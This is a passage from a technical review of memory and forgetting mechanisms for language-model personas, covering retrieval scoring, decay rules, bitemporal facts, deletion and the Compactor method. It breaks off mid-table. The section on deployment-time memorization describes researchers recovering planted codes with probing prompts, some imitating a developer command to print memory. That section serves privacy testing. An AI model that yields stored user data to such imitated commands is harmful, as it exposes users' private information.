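The evaluation of UXAgent did not isolate the effect of these weights. Sixty personas shopped for a jacket, and five user experience researchers examined the results. On average, they rated the data 3 out of 5 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness. They found the simulated behaviour "not like real humans" because it was "very detailed". The software may have given this impression by turning each section of a page into a written observation, from top to bottom, which few shoppers would do in their heads, but the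 study did not test this explanation.

UXAgent also generates thoughts unrelated to the task, to imitate a wandering mind. It stores these and its reflections under the same label, "thought", so both get the same type weight, and a reader of the store cannot use the type to tell an unrelated thought from a conclusion drawn from evidence.

*GATSim* (2025), a simulation of urban travellers, searches memories by keyword, meaning, and closeness in place and time, and combines each of these with recency and importance. A commuter approaching a bridge at eight in the morning could then recall last week's traffic jam there, even if the record shares no words with the description of the current situation.

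### Notes that link and change

In Smallville, an observation keeps its text, and only reflections connect it to other records. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its memory on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping many small, linked notes. Each A-MEM note has seven parts: the original content, a time, keywords, tags, a sentence or so of context, an embedding of all this text, and links to other notes. A model writes the keywords, tags and context.

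When a new note arrives, the software finds the existing notes with the most similar embeddings and prompts the model to select which ones to link to the new note. The model then determines whether to update the context, keywords or tags of those neighbours based on the new information, a step that Xu and colleagues call memory evolution. Each updated note replaces its earlier version. Retrieval ranks notes by similarity alone, with no scores for recency or importance, and usually returns ten notes.

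The tests used GPT-4o-mini and questions about long conversations. Scores are F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, from 0 to 100.

| Question type | Notes only | Notes and links | Full A-MEM | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs one conversation | 9.65 | 21.35 | 27.02 | 25.02 |
| Needs several conversations | 24.55 | 31.24 | 45.85 | 18.41 |
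| Concerns time | 7.77 | 10.13 | 12.14 | 12.04 |
| Needs outside knowledge | 13.28 | 39.17 | 44.65 | 40.36 |
| Has no answer in the text | 15.32 | 44.16 | 50.03 | 69.23 |

Evolution helped most with questions that draw on several conversations, as one would expect when notes absorb related information, but did little for questions about time. The full transcript did much better on questions with no answer, which matters for a persona that ought to admit when it doesn't know something. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, a plain search of raw dialogue beat systems that summarize or link, which is another reason not to assume that elaborate notes are worth the effort.

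Replacing notes makes it harder to check later what a persona knew at a given time. Suppose Marcus has a note of Tuesday's chat with Dana about her interview, and learns on Saturday that she is behind on her rent. A-MEM might change the context of Tuesday's note to "Dana, who is short of money, is looking for better-paid work" but keep Tuesday's date. Anyone who read the store on Sunday would conclude that Marcus had known about the money since Tuesday, and might think his cheerful question on Wednesday was callous. Dana's own words would remain, because evolution doesn't change a note's content, but the earlier context would be gone.

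*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that A-MEM's released code decides on links and evolution in a single model call, whereas the A-MEM paper describes separate stages. A log of that call shows both decisions together, so it's harder to tell whether a new link prompted a change. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) borrows from A-MEM for large document collections but archives old material instead of deleting it, so that people can audit the changes.

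### Facts that stop being true

The date on a record doesn't show how long the recorded fact stays true. *Time and Space* (2026) makes this point about the memory stream, which timestamps each memory but doesn't record how long the facts in it are valid. If Marcus hears in March that Dana works at a bakery, the record will keep its March date whether she stays for a week or thirty years.

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory system built on a knowledge graph, a network in which people and things are points and facts are the links between them. For example, the fact "Kendra loves Adidas shoes" links Kendra to the shoes (Zep, *Context Graph overview*). The system keeps the original messages, which it calls episodes, and uses a model to extract facts from them. It links each fact to its source episodes, so either can be looked up from the other. A further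 layer groups closely connected people and things and summarizes each group.

Each fact has four dates. Two of them mark when it began and ceased to be true in the world, and the other two mark when the system recorded it and when it learned that the fact no longer held. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls these two timelines valid time and transaction time. Suppose that on 3 March Dana tells Marcus she has worked at the bakery since January. On 21 March she tells him that she started at the hospital on the 16th. Marcus's store would then contain:

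| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana works at the bakery | January | 16 March | 3 March | 21 March |
| Dana works at the hospital | 16 March | – | 21 March | – |

On 18 March, Marcus still thought Dana worked at the bakery, although she was already working at the hospital. A store with only the first two dates would give the wrong answer about his belief, and one with only the last two would be wrong about her job. Simulated people often have outdated beliefs about one another, so they need both timelines more than most assistants do.

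The software fills in these dates by interpreting expressions such as "two weeks ago" relative to the time of the message. When a new fact arrives, a model compares it with related facts. If it contradicts an old fact for an overlapping period, the software keeps the old fact but ends its validity when the new one begins. The newer information always takes priority. This rule is reasonable for a customer who changes address, but in a town full of gossip, a false rumour that Dana had quit would end the validity of a true fact just as a real resignation would.

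*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that Zep can recall where a user lived in February even after the user has moved. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Zep searches by meaning, matching words and links, and then prints each fact's dates in the prompt. The model can answer correctly about February if the search happens to return the old address. Ding and colleagues describe Engram, which also keeps two timelines but can search the store as it stood at a chosen past moment. This suits questions about what a persona believed on a given day.

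Zep's developers report higher accuracy than earlier systems, but a rival team's comparison was less favourable. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems on users whose preferences change. With GPT-4o-mini, Zep scored 50.8% on questions about how a preference had developed, about the same as Mem0 (50.6%), which updates and deletes its entries. On questions about a user's latest preference, Zep scored 44.0% and Mem0 60.5%. The rival team's own system, QUMem, scored highest on both, with 61.1% and 63.9%. The team may have tuned QUMem more carefully than the other systems, but storing periods of validity in Zep did not guarantee that the model would pick out the current fact.

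### Keeping the original words

A-MEM and Zep both need a model to process every new event, which costs money and introduces mistakes that later steps can compound. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses models sparingly when storing memories. It saves each conversational turn unchanged, along with its time, its session and who produced it. It then splits the turn into sentences with ordinary software, computes an embedding for each sentence, and links the sentence to its original turn. A model still writes summaries of recent sessions and a profile of the user, but these can be checked against the original turns.

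Search starts with the sentences that best match the query. The software finds the full turn containing each sentence, then adds the turn before it and the two after it, because isolated turns can be hard to understand. For example, the reply "The one by the station" makes little sense without the earlier question about restaurants, and it may not resemble the query. Another model ranks these groups of turns, and the answering model receives the best ones in chronological order.

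In the developers' own tests, changes to how records are retrieved improved accuracy more than changes to how they are written. Tuning the number of records retrieved added 4.2 percentage points and improving the layout of the retrieved text added 2.0, while splitting turns into sentences added 0.8. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern.

A simulated neighbour shouldn't repeat a month-old conversation word for word, so a designer can keep the full transcript in an archive that only researchers can search and let the persona retrieve from a less exact version. Researchers can then see both what was said and what the persona could retrieve.

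### What a record needs if someone is to check it

None of these designs, as described, keeps everything a later check would need. Smallville keeps pointers for its reflections but no periods of validity, Zep keeps four dates but no importance ratings, and A-MEM overwrites its notes. QUMem's compact record covers part of what a check would need. Each memory has content, a type, the position of the latest conversation turn that supports it, and a list of all the supporting turns. The types distinguish facts (a user joined a swimming club) from preferences (the user prefers supportive classes) and broader inferences (the user avoids high-pressure exercise). MemOS, which the MemMachine paper reviews, adds version histories and rules about who may read a memory.

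Combining these ideas gives the following fields, with Marcus's record of his chat with Dana as the example.

| Field | Example | What a checker can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and owner | 412, Marcus | Whose memory it is |
| Original text | Dana's exact words about the interview | Whether a summary lost or added anything |
| Type | Observation, as opposed to a plan, reflection, stray thought or initial description | Whether the record reports an event, an intention or a conclusion |
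| Source | Dana, speaking to Marcus in person | How the information reached him |
| Time of event and time of writing | 3 March, 18:00 and 18:01 | What he could have known at a given moment |
| Period of validity | Interview pending until 6 March | Whether the information was still current when he used it |
| Importance | 4, with the model and prompt that produced it | Why the record ranked high or low |
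| Supporting records | None, because he heard it himself | What a conclusion rests on |
| Versions | Context changed on 7 March, earlier text kept | What the record contained when he answered |
| Retrievals | 7 March, 10:15 | How fresh the record counted as on any date |

The last field has to be a list of retrieval times. Smallville's records keep only the most recent one, so nobody can later recalculate how the software ranked a record on an earlier day.

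The system also needs a log of searches, because a record doesn't include the others it competed with. For each call to the model, the log should contain the query, the unscaled scores of all the candidates, the weights, and the text that entered the prompt. If Nina's log gave only the total for the break-up, a reader would see it fall from 1.25 to 0.98 and might think the memory had faded. The unscaled scores would show that the memory hadn't changed, and that the total fell because the college letter widened the range used for scaling.

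## How is decay computed, and what does it make a persona lose?

The text of a record in a memory store stays the same until software changes it, so a designer who wants a persona to forget has to add a decay rule. Decay rules lower a record's score, or its chance of recall, as time passes. Most use an exponential curve, which lowers the value by the same fraction in each equal period of time.

### What a factor of 0.995 does

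Smallville's recency score is 0.995ʰ after h game hours without retrieval. The half-life is the time at which this reaches one half:

h = ln 0.5 / ln 0.995 ≈ 138 hours, or 5.8 days

Recency is 0.89 after 24 hours, 0.43 after 168 hours (a week) and 0.03 after 30 days. These figures suggest that a resident who did nothing for a month would have lost almost everything from before it. In fact the resident would lose nothing, because the software rescales recency before using it. Suppose every record grows d hours older. Each recency value r becomes c · r, where c = 0.995ᵈ, and the scaled value is

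(c · r − c · lowest) / (c · highest − c · lowest) = (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The factor c cancels, and the scores for importance and relevance don't depend on age. So if nothing new arrives and the software retrieves nothing for 30 days, each record's total for the same question stays the same.

For Nina, the schoolgirl with three memories, the recency of her chemistry class drops from 0.887 to 0.024 over 30 days, but its scaled recency stays at 0.81 and its total at 2.14. Suppose she records one new event, a late bus, with the same importance and similarity as the breakfast.

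| Record | Total at first | Total 30 days later | Total 30 days later, with the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late bus | – | – | 1.00 |
| Breakfast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Break-up | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Chemistry class | 2.14 | 2.14 | 1.35 |

The bus record gets the highest scaled recency, which pushes the three older records close together near the bottom of the scale. The class still ranks first, but its lead over the break-up shrinks from 0.89 to 0.10. In a busy town, new observations arrive at every step, so the scaled recency of old records does fall. But if a researcher pauses a persona for a simulated month and then interviews it again, it will remember exactly as well as before. A designer who wants the month to affect recall can leave recency unscaled, since it already lies between 0 and 1. The score for Nina's class would then fall to 1.36 after 30 days, even without the bus.

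This rule reorders memories but never removes any. With equal weights, age can lower a record's score by at most one point out of three, so an old record with the highest importance and relevance still scores 2.00. Nina loses a memory only when higher-ranked records fill the prompt, and a question that matches the memory better can bring it back. The software would need a cut-off to exclude records by age alone. A minimum recency of 0.1, for example, would exclude a memory after about 19 days without retrieval.

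Multiplying by the decay factor makes age matter more. LifeMem, which Wang and colleagues built to simulate survey respondents, ranks life events by

score = similarity · exp(−0.105 · waves elapsed)

An event loses about 10% of its score with each wave of the survey and half of it after 6.6 waves. After 14 waves it keeps 23%, so an event with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.18 and ranks below a current event with a similarity of 0.20. A recent event of little relevance can therefore displace an old one that answers the question, although the store still keeps every event.

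### Lower ranking, chance, summary and deletion

Designers use the word "forgetting" for at least four operations, which have different consequences for a persona and for anyone who inspects it. The table shows what each operation does to Marcus's record that Dana has a job interview on Friday.

| Operation | Effect on Marcus | Can the memory return? | What the store shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
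| Lower ranking | He mentions the interview only if the question points to it | Yes, with a better-matching question or fewer competing records | The full record |
| Probabilistic recall | He sometimes remembers and sometimes doesn't | Yes, on another draw | The full record |
| Summarizing | He knows that Dana is looking for work, but not about Friday | Only if an original survives elsewhere | The shorter text |
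| Deletion | He has no record of the conversation | No, unless a copy survives | Nothing, or a note that a record existed |

When recall is probabilistic, a persona can forget and then remember the same event within a single conversation if the software makes a fresh draw for each question. For example, if Marcus's record of the interview has a 37% chance of recall and a neighbour asks him about it three times in a row, he has a 75% chance of remembering at least once. Making one draw per simulated day and saving the result would prevent this inconsistency. A researcher could also check the saved draw to see why he didn't mention the interview.

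*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to move between these operations in stages. Its system reduces a record through six levels of detail, including a summary that keeps half of the original detail and a gist that keeps a quarter. The last level is a tombstone, which records only that a memory once existed. A tombstone would let a researcher distinguish a persona that forgot something from one that never knew it.

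### Memories that last longer with use

In Smallville, retrieving a record resets its clock, but the record then decays at the same rate as before. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, slow the decay as well. Their rule follows the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885:

retention = exp(−t / S)

Here t is the time since the last recall and S is the strength of the memory. S starts at 1, and each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to 0. Suppose t is measured in days, and Marcus learns on the same day that Dana has an interview and that her cat is ill. The interview comes up again on days 1, 3 and 6, but nobody mentions the cat again.

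| Day | Strength of the interview memory | Days since its last recall | Retention of the interview | Retention of the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

The table shows the values just before any recall that day. After each recall, the next gap can be a day longer with the same retention, so a few well-spaced conversations keep the interview available while the memory of the cat disappears.

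If the software uses retention to decide what to delete, how often it checks also affects how many memories survive. A program that checks once, on day 3, keeps exp(−3), or 5%, of the memories that nobody recalls. A program that uses the same formula but makes a separate draw each day, with that day's retention, keeps exp(−1) · exp(−2) · exp(−3), or 0.25%, which is one twentieth as many.

Strengthening records through use can also entrench whichever one the software happened to retrieve first. Suppose neighbours ask Marcus every day how Dana is, the two records match this question equally well, and the prompt has room for only one. On day 1 the records tie, and the software picks the interview at random. On day 2 the interview has a retention of exp(−1/2), or 0.61, and the cat has exp(−2), or 0.14, so the interview wins again. By day 4 the figures are 0.78 and 0.02. If the software had picked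 the cat on day 1, Marcus would always ask after the cat instead, even though neither event mattered more to him and nothing in his description explains the difference.

Rana, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Oblivion*, limit this in two ways. Their system strengthens only the memories that contributed to the answer, so a record doesn't gain strength merely by appearing in the prompt. It also caps the strength. The retention rule has the same shape as MemoryBank's, but applies to groups of memories on one topic:

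retention = exp(−n / S), with S = (U + F + ε) · T

Here n is the number of conversational turns since the system last used the topic. U measures how useful the topic has been and F how often the system uses it, each from 0 to 1. T sets the overall pace of decay, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Since U and F cannot exceed 1, S can barely exceed 2T, while MemoryBank's S grows with every recall. With T at 10, a topic with U and F at 0.9 has a retention of 0.57 after ten turns, and one with both at 0.1 has 0.007. The system never deletes the low-retention topic, so a later question can revive it.

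These limits slow entrenchment but don't prevent it, because a memory has to reach the prompt before it can contribute to an answer. In one test with GPT-4.1-mini, Oblivion answered 90.6% of questions about long chat histories correctly, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary search. The two systems also differ in how they organize memories and decide when to search, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of decay.

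### Should some things fade faster than others?

All the rules so far start every new memory at the same rate of decay. That rarely suits a collection of facts, because some go out of date faster than others. Where someone parked this morning is useless by evening, while her occupation may stay the same for years. *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) sets the rate by type of content, an idea taken from western scrub jays, which hide both worms and peanuts. The jays go back for the worms after a short delay but prefer the peanuts after a long one, when the worms have rotted.

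Their system, ScrubJay-MEM, has a language model sort each new memory into one of four types and assign two numbers, a perishability π and a time horizon τ:

| Type | Perishability π | Horizon τ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable knowledge | 0.05–0.15 | Weeks to months | Occupation, home city |
| Procedural | 0.2–0.4 | Days to weeks | Preferred style of writing code |
| Task-specific | 0.5–0.7 | Hours to days | The current project |
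| Ephemeral | 0.8–1.0 | Minutes to hours | The time of today's meeting |

The usefulness of a memory then falls with its age:

U = V · exp(−π · age / τ)

A memory starts with the value V and has a half-life of 0.69 · τ / π. Dana's occupation, with a π of 0.1 and a τ of 60 days, would have a half-life of 416 days, while her plan for lunch, with a π of 0.9 and a τ of three hours, would have a half-life of 2.3 hours. At the end of each session, the system deletes memories whose usefulness has fallen below a threshold, unless they have strong links to others. It can also revise these numbers later. When Dana finds a job, for example, one call to the model can estimate how the news changes π, τ and V, and the software then adjusts all the memories that resemble it.

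When memories are deleted based on their labels, a wrong label can erase something important. If the model fails to return a usable label, ScrubJay-MEM falls back on keywords, and the word "today" marks a memory as ephemeral. A record that Dana's mother died today could then fade as fast as a lunch plan. Bhandari and colleagues warn that their system could silently drop medical or financial information in this way, and they advise against deleting memories based on the label alone. The four types also reflect how long information stays useful to an assistant, which is a poor guide to what a neighbour would remember.

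To test the decay rule, the researchers wrote 20 sets of 96 invented memories and asked 1,320 questions about them after delays of up to 60 sessions. A system had to give the right fact and judge whether it still held. Some delays were new to the system, and the main score compares its accuracy at an unfamiliar medium delay with its accuracy at a familiar short and a familiar long one:

gap = accuracy (short) + accuracy (long) − 2 · accuracy (medium)

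ScrubJay-MEM scored 0.108 with decay and 0.019 without it. Bhandari and colleagues read a positive score as a success and conclude that decay helps the system cope with unfamiliar delays. But a positive score under their printed formula means that accuracy at the medium delay was below the average for the other two delays. They also write that a system with a good model of time should score about zero, and the version without decay did better by that standard. Even if the formula was printed with the wrong sign, the score is a weak guide to quality, because a control that answered at random scored 0.071.

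Decay barely changed accuracy. The full system answered 37.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.8% without decay. A much simpler method reached 67.2% by giving a language model the retrieved memories, their ages and an explanation of how quickly each type goes out of date. That method calls a model for every question, whereas ScrubJay-MEM returned its top record as the answer. A persona needs a model call to speak anyway, so saving that call matters less for simulations than for a plain search tool.

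The benefit on other tests depended on the model and the task. On questions about the order of events in long narratives, ScrubJay-MEM scored highest of six systems when all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, with 61.6 compared with 58.9 for the runner-up, Mem0. On a larger model, Qwen3 30B, it scored 72.8, below the 78.7 of a standard similarity search. On tasks in which a later statement replaces an earlier one and the system has to see both, it scored 7.6 compared with 22.4 for the same search, because the decay had hidden the earlier statements.

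### Forgetting to fit a budget

A store can also forget because it is full. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, designed the Memory-Aware Retention Schema (MaRS), in which every record has a cost in tokens and the whole store has a budget. When a new memory exceeds the budget, the software applies a forgetting policy until the rest fits. MaRS can rank the records by value for money:

score = (estimated usefulness − λ · sensitivity) / tokens

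Sensitivity measures how private the content is, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much weight sensitivity gets. A long record about someone's illness must therefore be more useful than a short one about the weather to be kept.

Alqithami compared six policies in a benchmark called FiFA (Forgetful but Faithful Agent). Each policy ran from ten random starting points at each of five budgets, from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, for a total of 300 simulated runs. Agents with different personalities attended social gatherings, worked on projects, learned facts, handled crises and reflected on their past. The composite score weights narrative coherence and completed goals at 25% each, accurate references to people at 20%, and privacy and cost efficiency at 15% each.

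In the abstract, Alqithami reports that the hybrid policy did best, with a composite of about 0.911. The main results table contradicts this:

| Policy | What it removes first | Coherence | Goals completed | Cost efficiency | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drop | Any record, by chance | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.935 | 0.635 |
| First in, first out | The oldest record | 0.529 | 0.061 | 0.941 | 0.602 |
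| Priority decay | The record with the lowest mix of type, recency and use | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.825 | 0.601 |
| Least recently used | The record that has gone unused longest | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.887 | 0.590 |
| Hybrid | Stale records; it then condenses similar ones and drops those of low value | 0.590 | 0.069 | 0.730 | 0.589 |

The hybrid came last of the five policies in the table. The table omits the sixth, which replaces groups of related episodes with summaries, because Alqithami had not finalized its results. The 0.911 also can't come from the same scores and weights, because with only 6.9% of goals completed, the hybrid would score 0.767 even with perfect results on everything else.

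The composite score favours policies that do little work, which accounts for about two-thirds of the random policy's lead over the hybrid. It also checks the references an agent makes to people, so an agent that seldom mentions anybody makes few mistakes, and every policy scored at least 0.99 on that measure. Alqithami points out both problems and writes that the hybrid and priority policies rise when the composite gives more weight to completed goals and less to cost. According to the table, that change alone could not put either policy ahead of random deletion, which also completed the most goals.

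Increasing the memory budget from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens made no significant difference to any of the five measures. The scenarios therefore probably seldom required the memories that the policies removed, so FiFA's results give a designer little reason to choose one policy over another.

Kerestecioglu and colleagues found a clearer effect of store size. They varied how much their system merged or forgot, then asked it 500 questions about chat histories of roughly 500 turns each.

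| What the system did | All questions | Questions that need several sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 78.4% | 67.7% |
| Removed near-duplicates | 76.8% | 61.7% |
| Removed near-duplicates and forgot down to 50,000 tokens | 76.2% | 62.4% |
| Removed near-duplicates and forgot down to 25,000 tokens | 76.8% | 62.4% |
| Forgot down to 10,000 tokens | 57.0% | 29.3% |
| Merged related turns into summaries | 48.4% | 40.6% |

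Halving the target from 50,000 to 25,000 tokens caused no measurable loss, but cutting it to 10,000 removed a quarter of the correct answers. Accuracy on questions about something the assistant had said in one session barely fell, from 94.6% to 92.9%. It fell by more than half on questions that combine several sessions, because these fail if any one piece is missing. A persona with a small store may therefore recall single remarks well but not notice that a friend's story has changed since last month.

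None of these versions isolates the effect of decay, although the architecture includes an exponential rule, exp(−0.001 · hours). Its half-life is 29 days, five times as long as Smallville's. The researchers chose that rate using records of 13,127 issues reported for VS Code, a code editor. They suggest that the best half-life depends on the rhythm of the activity, so designers have no reason to expect the same rate to suit gossip between neighbours.

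They also measured how well a message's age separates substantive messages from filler, using 50 artificial chat sessions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, age scored 0.51 and length 0.77. In these chats, a rule that discarded the oldest messages would have discarded substantive messages and filler at about the same rate. Real conversations could differ, because the model that wrote the chats may have spread filler evenly over time.

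### Does deleting a record delete the memory?

By the time the software deletes a record, other parts of the system may have used it. The conversation about Dana's interview may have gone into a summary of the week and a reflection about her unhappiness at work. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a 2026 study from the software company Workday, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured what such copies preserve. They planted random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in users' messages, had the system forget them, and then tried to recover them with prompts. Some prompts asked for the code directly, some asked what the assistant remembered about the user, and some imitated a developer's command to print the memory.

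The table shows how often the questions recovered a code from Google's Gemma 3 12B for each form in which the system had stored the messages.

| Stored form | No deletion | Original text deleted | Original and summaries treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Key facts | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| One sentence per session | 19% | 19% | 0% |

Summarizing had already dropped most of the codes by accident, but when a code did reach a summary, deleting the original message made no difference. GPT-4o-mini's result for key facts was nearly the same without deletion (20%) and with the original deleted (22%). Rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, removing the affected passages everywhere, and replacing the code with a "redacted" marker each brought the figure to zero on both models.

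The deletion tests used only 50 chat histories, so the true recovery rate could be as high as about 6% even though they found no recoveries. The test also counted only exact copies of a code. Summaries are meant to preserve facts, so one that drops a meaningless string may well keep a fact such as Dana's interview, possibly in different words. A fifth is therefore probably too low an estimate of the share of ordinary memories that survives.

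Chen and colleagues' simplest method of deletion removed a code from the original text without recalculating that text's embedding. A search may therefore still find the record because its embedding reflects the deleted code. They leave this problem to later work. If the software blanked out Marcus's note about the interview this way, a question about interviews could still retrieve the blanked note, which would take up one of the few places in his prompt.

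To delete a persona's memory thoroughly, the software must track what it derived from each record. In Smallville, reflections contain pointers to the records they cite, so a program could find the reflections that cite a deleted conversation. When MaRS receives an erasure request, it follows such links, removes what depends on the erased record, and rewrites the affected summaries without it. Links within one store don't lead to the other residents Marcus told, who may each have a record of hearing the news. In a design like LifeMem's, the event has also changed the weights of the persona's adapter, and removing the event from the store doesn't reverse that change.

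How much to delete depends on why the record is being deleted. If Marcus and Dana are fictional and a researcher only wants Marcus to forget, the program can remove the record and its derivatives from his store and keep a copy in an archive he can't search. If the record came from a real participant who has withdrawn from a study, the researcher also has to delete the archived copy, the saved prompts and any adapter trained on the record, because they hold the same information.

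## Can a model be made to forget as people do?

Decay and deletion determine which records reach a persona's prompt, but they don't change what the model can do with a record once it is there. If the software supplies five notes about Dana, the model playing Marcus can repeat all five word for word. A person who had read the same notes a minute earlier would forget some details and remember others only vaguely. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang and colleagues measured this difference by giving people and models the same ten tests.

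### Ten memory tests

Fifty adults took the tests online, and nine models took each test 50 times. The material disappeared from people's screens before they answered, but it stayed in the models' context windows. The table compares people's average scores with those of GPT-5.4 when its prompt contained only a description of the task.

| Test | What participants do | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
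| Digit span | Repeat ever longer lists of digits | 6.88 digits | 20 digits |
| Reverse digit span | Repeat the lists backwards | 5.90 digits | 20 digits |
| N-back | Say whether a letter matches one shown a few steps earlier | 86.6% | 93.1% |
| Word recognition | Say whether each word has appeared before, until the third mistake | 34.5 correct | 100 correct |
| Variable mapping | Keep track of who lives in which city as people move | 6.79 people | 8.84 people |
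| Map | Answer questions about routes | 10.98 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Crafting | Answer questions about how items combine | 12.57 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Story questions | Answer questions about the order of events | 7.96 of 10 | 9.80 of 10 |
| Factual questions | Answer questions about an encyclopedia passage | 7.08 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Story recall | Retell a story as exactly as possible | 0.604 similarity | 0.935 similarity |

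Wang and colleagues describe the models' memory as near-perfect on all ten tests, which fits most but not all of their results. Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored 10.58 on crafting, lower than people did. Qwen3-30B Instruct scored 0% on N-back, which is worse than guessing, so it probably gave its answers in the wrong format.

Averages can hide large differences between groups, so the researchers compare the full sets of scores. Their measure, humanlikeness, is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between people's scores and a model's:

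W = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

Here F(t) is the share of people who scored t or less, and G(t) is the same share for the model's runs, with all scores first divided by the range of the test. When the two groups are the same size, you can get the same number more easily by sorting both lists of scores, pairing them off in order, and averaging the gaps.

Suppose three people recall 6, 7 and 8 digits on a test scored from 0 to 20, and a model recalls 20 in each of three runs. The gaps are 14, 13 and 12, which average 13. Dividing by 20 gives a distance of 0.65, and subtracting that from 1 gives a humanlikeness of 0.35. If the model recalled 7 digits every time, the gaps would be 1, 0 and 1, and humanlikeness would be 0.97. It would be that high even though the model's three runs were identical, and regardless of which digits the model got wrong.

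### Asking a model to forget

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried one prompt that told the model to simulate a human participant, and another that added a reminder that people have limited memory and make mistakes. On digit span, the first prompt changed almost nothing. The reminder lowered Qwen3-30B Thinking from 20 digits to 4.34, well below the human average, but left Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at 20. On variable mapping, the reminder raised GPT-5.4's score from 8.84 to a perfect 10, possibly because the longer prompts also describe the test procedure in more detail. The reminder worked most consistently on story recall, perhaps because a loose retelling is easy to imitate.

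GPT-5.4 performed more like a human on tests of digit span and word recognition when the prompt included five participants' complete answers, with their mistakes, from the same test. Answers from one test didn't help with the other, although both draw on working memory. This limits the method's use for personas, because a researcher seldom has transcripts of real people trying to recall the conversation that a persona like Marcus is supposed to half-remember.

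Telling a model how accurate to be is no more reliable. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with 2,359 real Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11, who answered questions about short texts. The real pupils got 68.7% right. Six models, told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who may not always be correct, got between 95.6% and 98.5%. The researchers then told two of the models that the pupil answers only 65–70% of questions correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about 7 percentage points of the real average, while Llama 3.3 70B answered almost exactly as before.

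Newer models have the same problem. In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026) tested 27 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on short passages about invented things. The models were generally far more accurate than people when the prompt included the passage, and this held for all four prompts the researchers used.

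Simulated patients often depend on this kind of instruction. *DischargeBench* (2026) gives each patient accurate, partial or poor recall of their medical history, and for poor recall it instructs the model to forget even major events and sometimes contradict itself. *MoBayes* (2026) varies recall in a similar way. *LETGAMES* (2026) simulates patients with cognitive impairment using a prompt that calls the conversation history "your fuzzy memory". For moderate impairment, the instruction is to remember one or two items out of every three to five. The full history remains legible in the prompt. Because models respond so differently to such instructions, a designer would have to test each model to find out whether a patient with "poor" recall actually recalls less.

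An instruction also has to hold throughout a conversation. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated pupils with assigned gaps and misconceptions. They chose conversations in which the pupil had departed from its profile at least once, so the sample doesn't show how common departures are. In 37% to 67% of the departures, depending on the lesson, the pupil showed knowledge or used methods that it shouldn't have had.

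The researchers then took cases of excessive competence and put the teacher's question to GPT-5.3-chat again. In a subtraction lesson, the model violated the profile 62% of the time when it received the question alone and 88% when it received the original conversation first. In a science lesson, the figures were 22% and 37%. GPT-5.5 violated profiles slightly more often in conversation when it was set to reason at length before answering. These pupils were supposed to lack knowledge rather than forget events, but the instruction fails for a similar reason, because the model still has the information the prompt tells it not to use.

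### Four entries and no source text

Wang and colleagues' alternative, the Compactor, takes the material away. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads the material and writes notes to a store with room for four entries. It can add, overwrite or delete entries, but the software rejects a fifth.
2. When the model has finished, the software removes the original material.
3. A new call to the model contains only the four entries and the question, and the model answers from those.

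The number four comes from the psychologist Nelson Cowan, who estimated in 2001 that people can hold about four chunks in working memory. A chunk can combine several related details, such as a name and a role. After a chat over the fence, Marcus might keep entries about Dana's interview, her cat, the hedge and a parcel. If someone later asks what Dana said about her sister, the model has no record of it.

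In the notation for a call introduced earlier, a model that is told to forget produces its answer from

p(y | source, instruction, question)

and one that uses the Compactor produces it from

p(y | entries, question)

In the second formula, the source can influence the answer only through the entries. If two different conversations lead to the same four entries, the model must give the same range of answers about both, however capable it is. It may guess a missing detail from general knowledge, but it can't look the detail up. If the model is instead told to forget, it still has the detail and must also work out what a person would have forgotten and answer as if it had forgotten the same things. A cap on how many records a search returns limits the model for the same reason the Compactor does, although the model can still quote the retrieved records exactly.

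The table shows digit spans and average humanlikeness over the ten tests for six of the nine models. "Reminder" refers to the prompt about limited memory.

| Model | Digits, task only | Digits, reminder | Digits, Compactor | Humanlikeness, task only | Humanlikeness, reminder | Humanlikeness, Compactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.603 | 0.603 | 0.672 |
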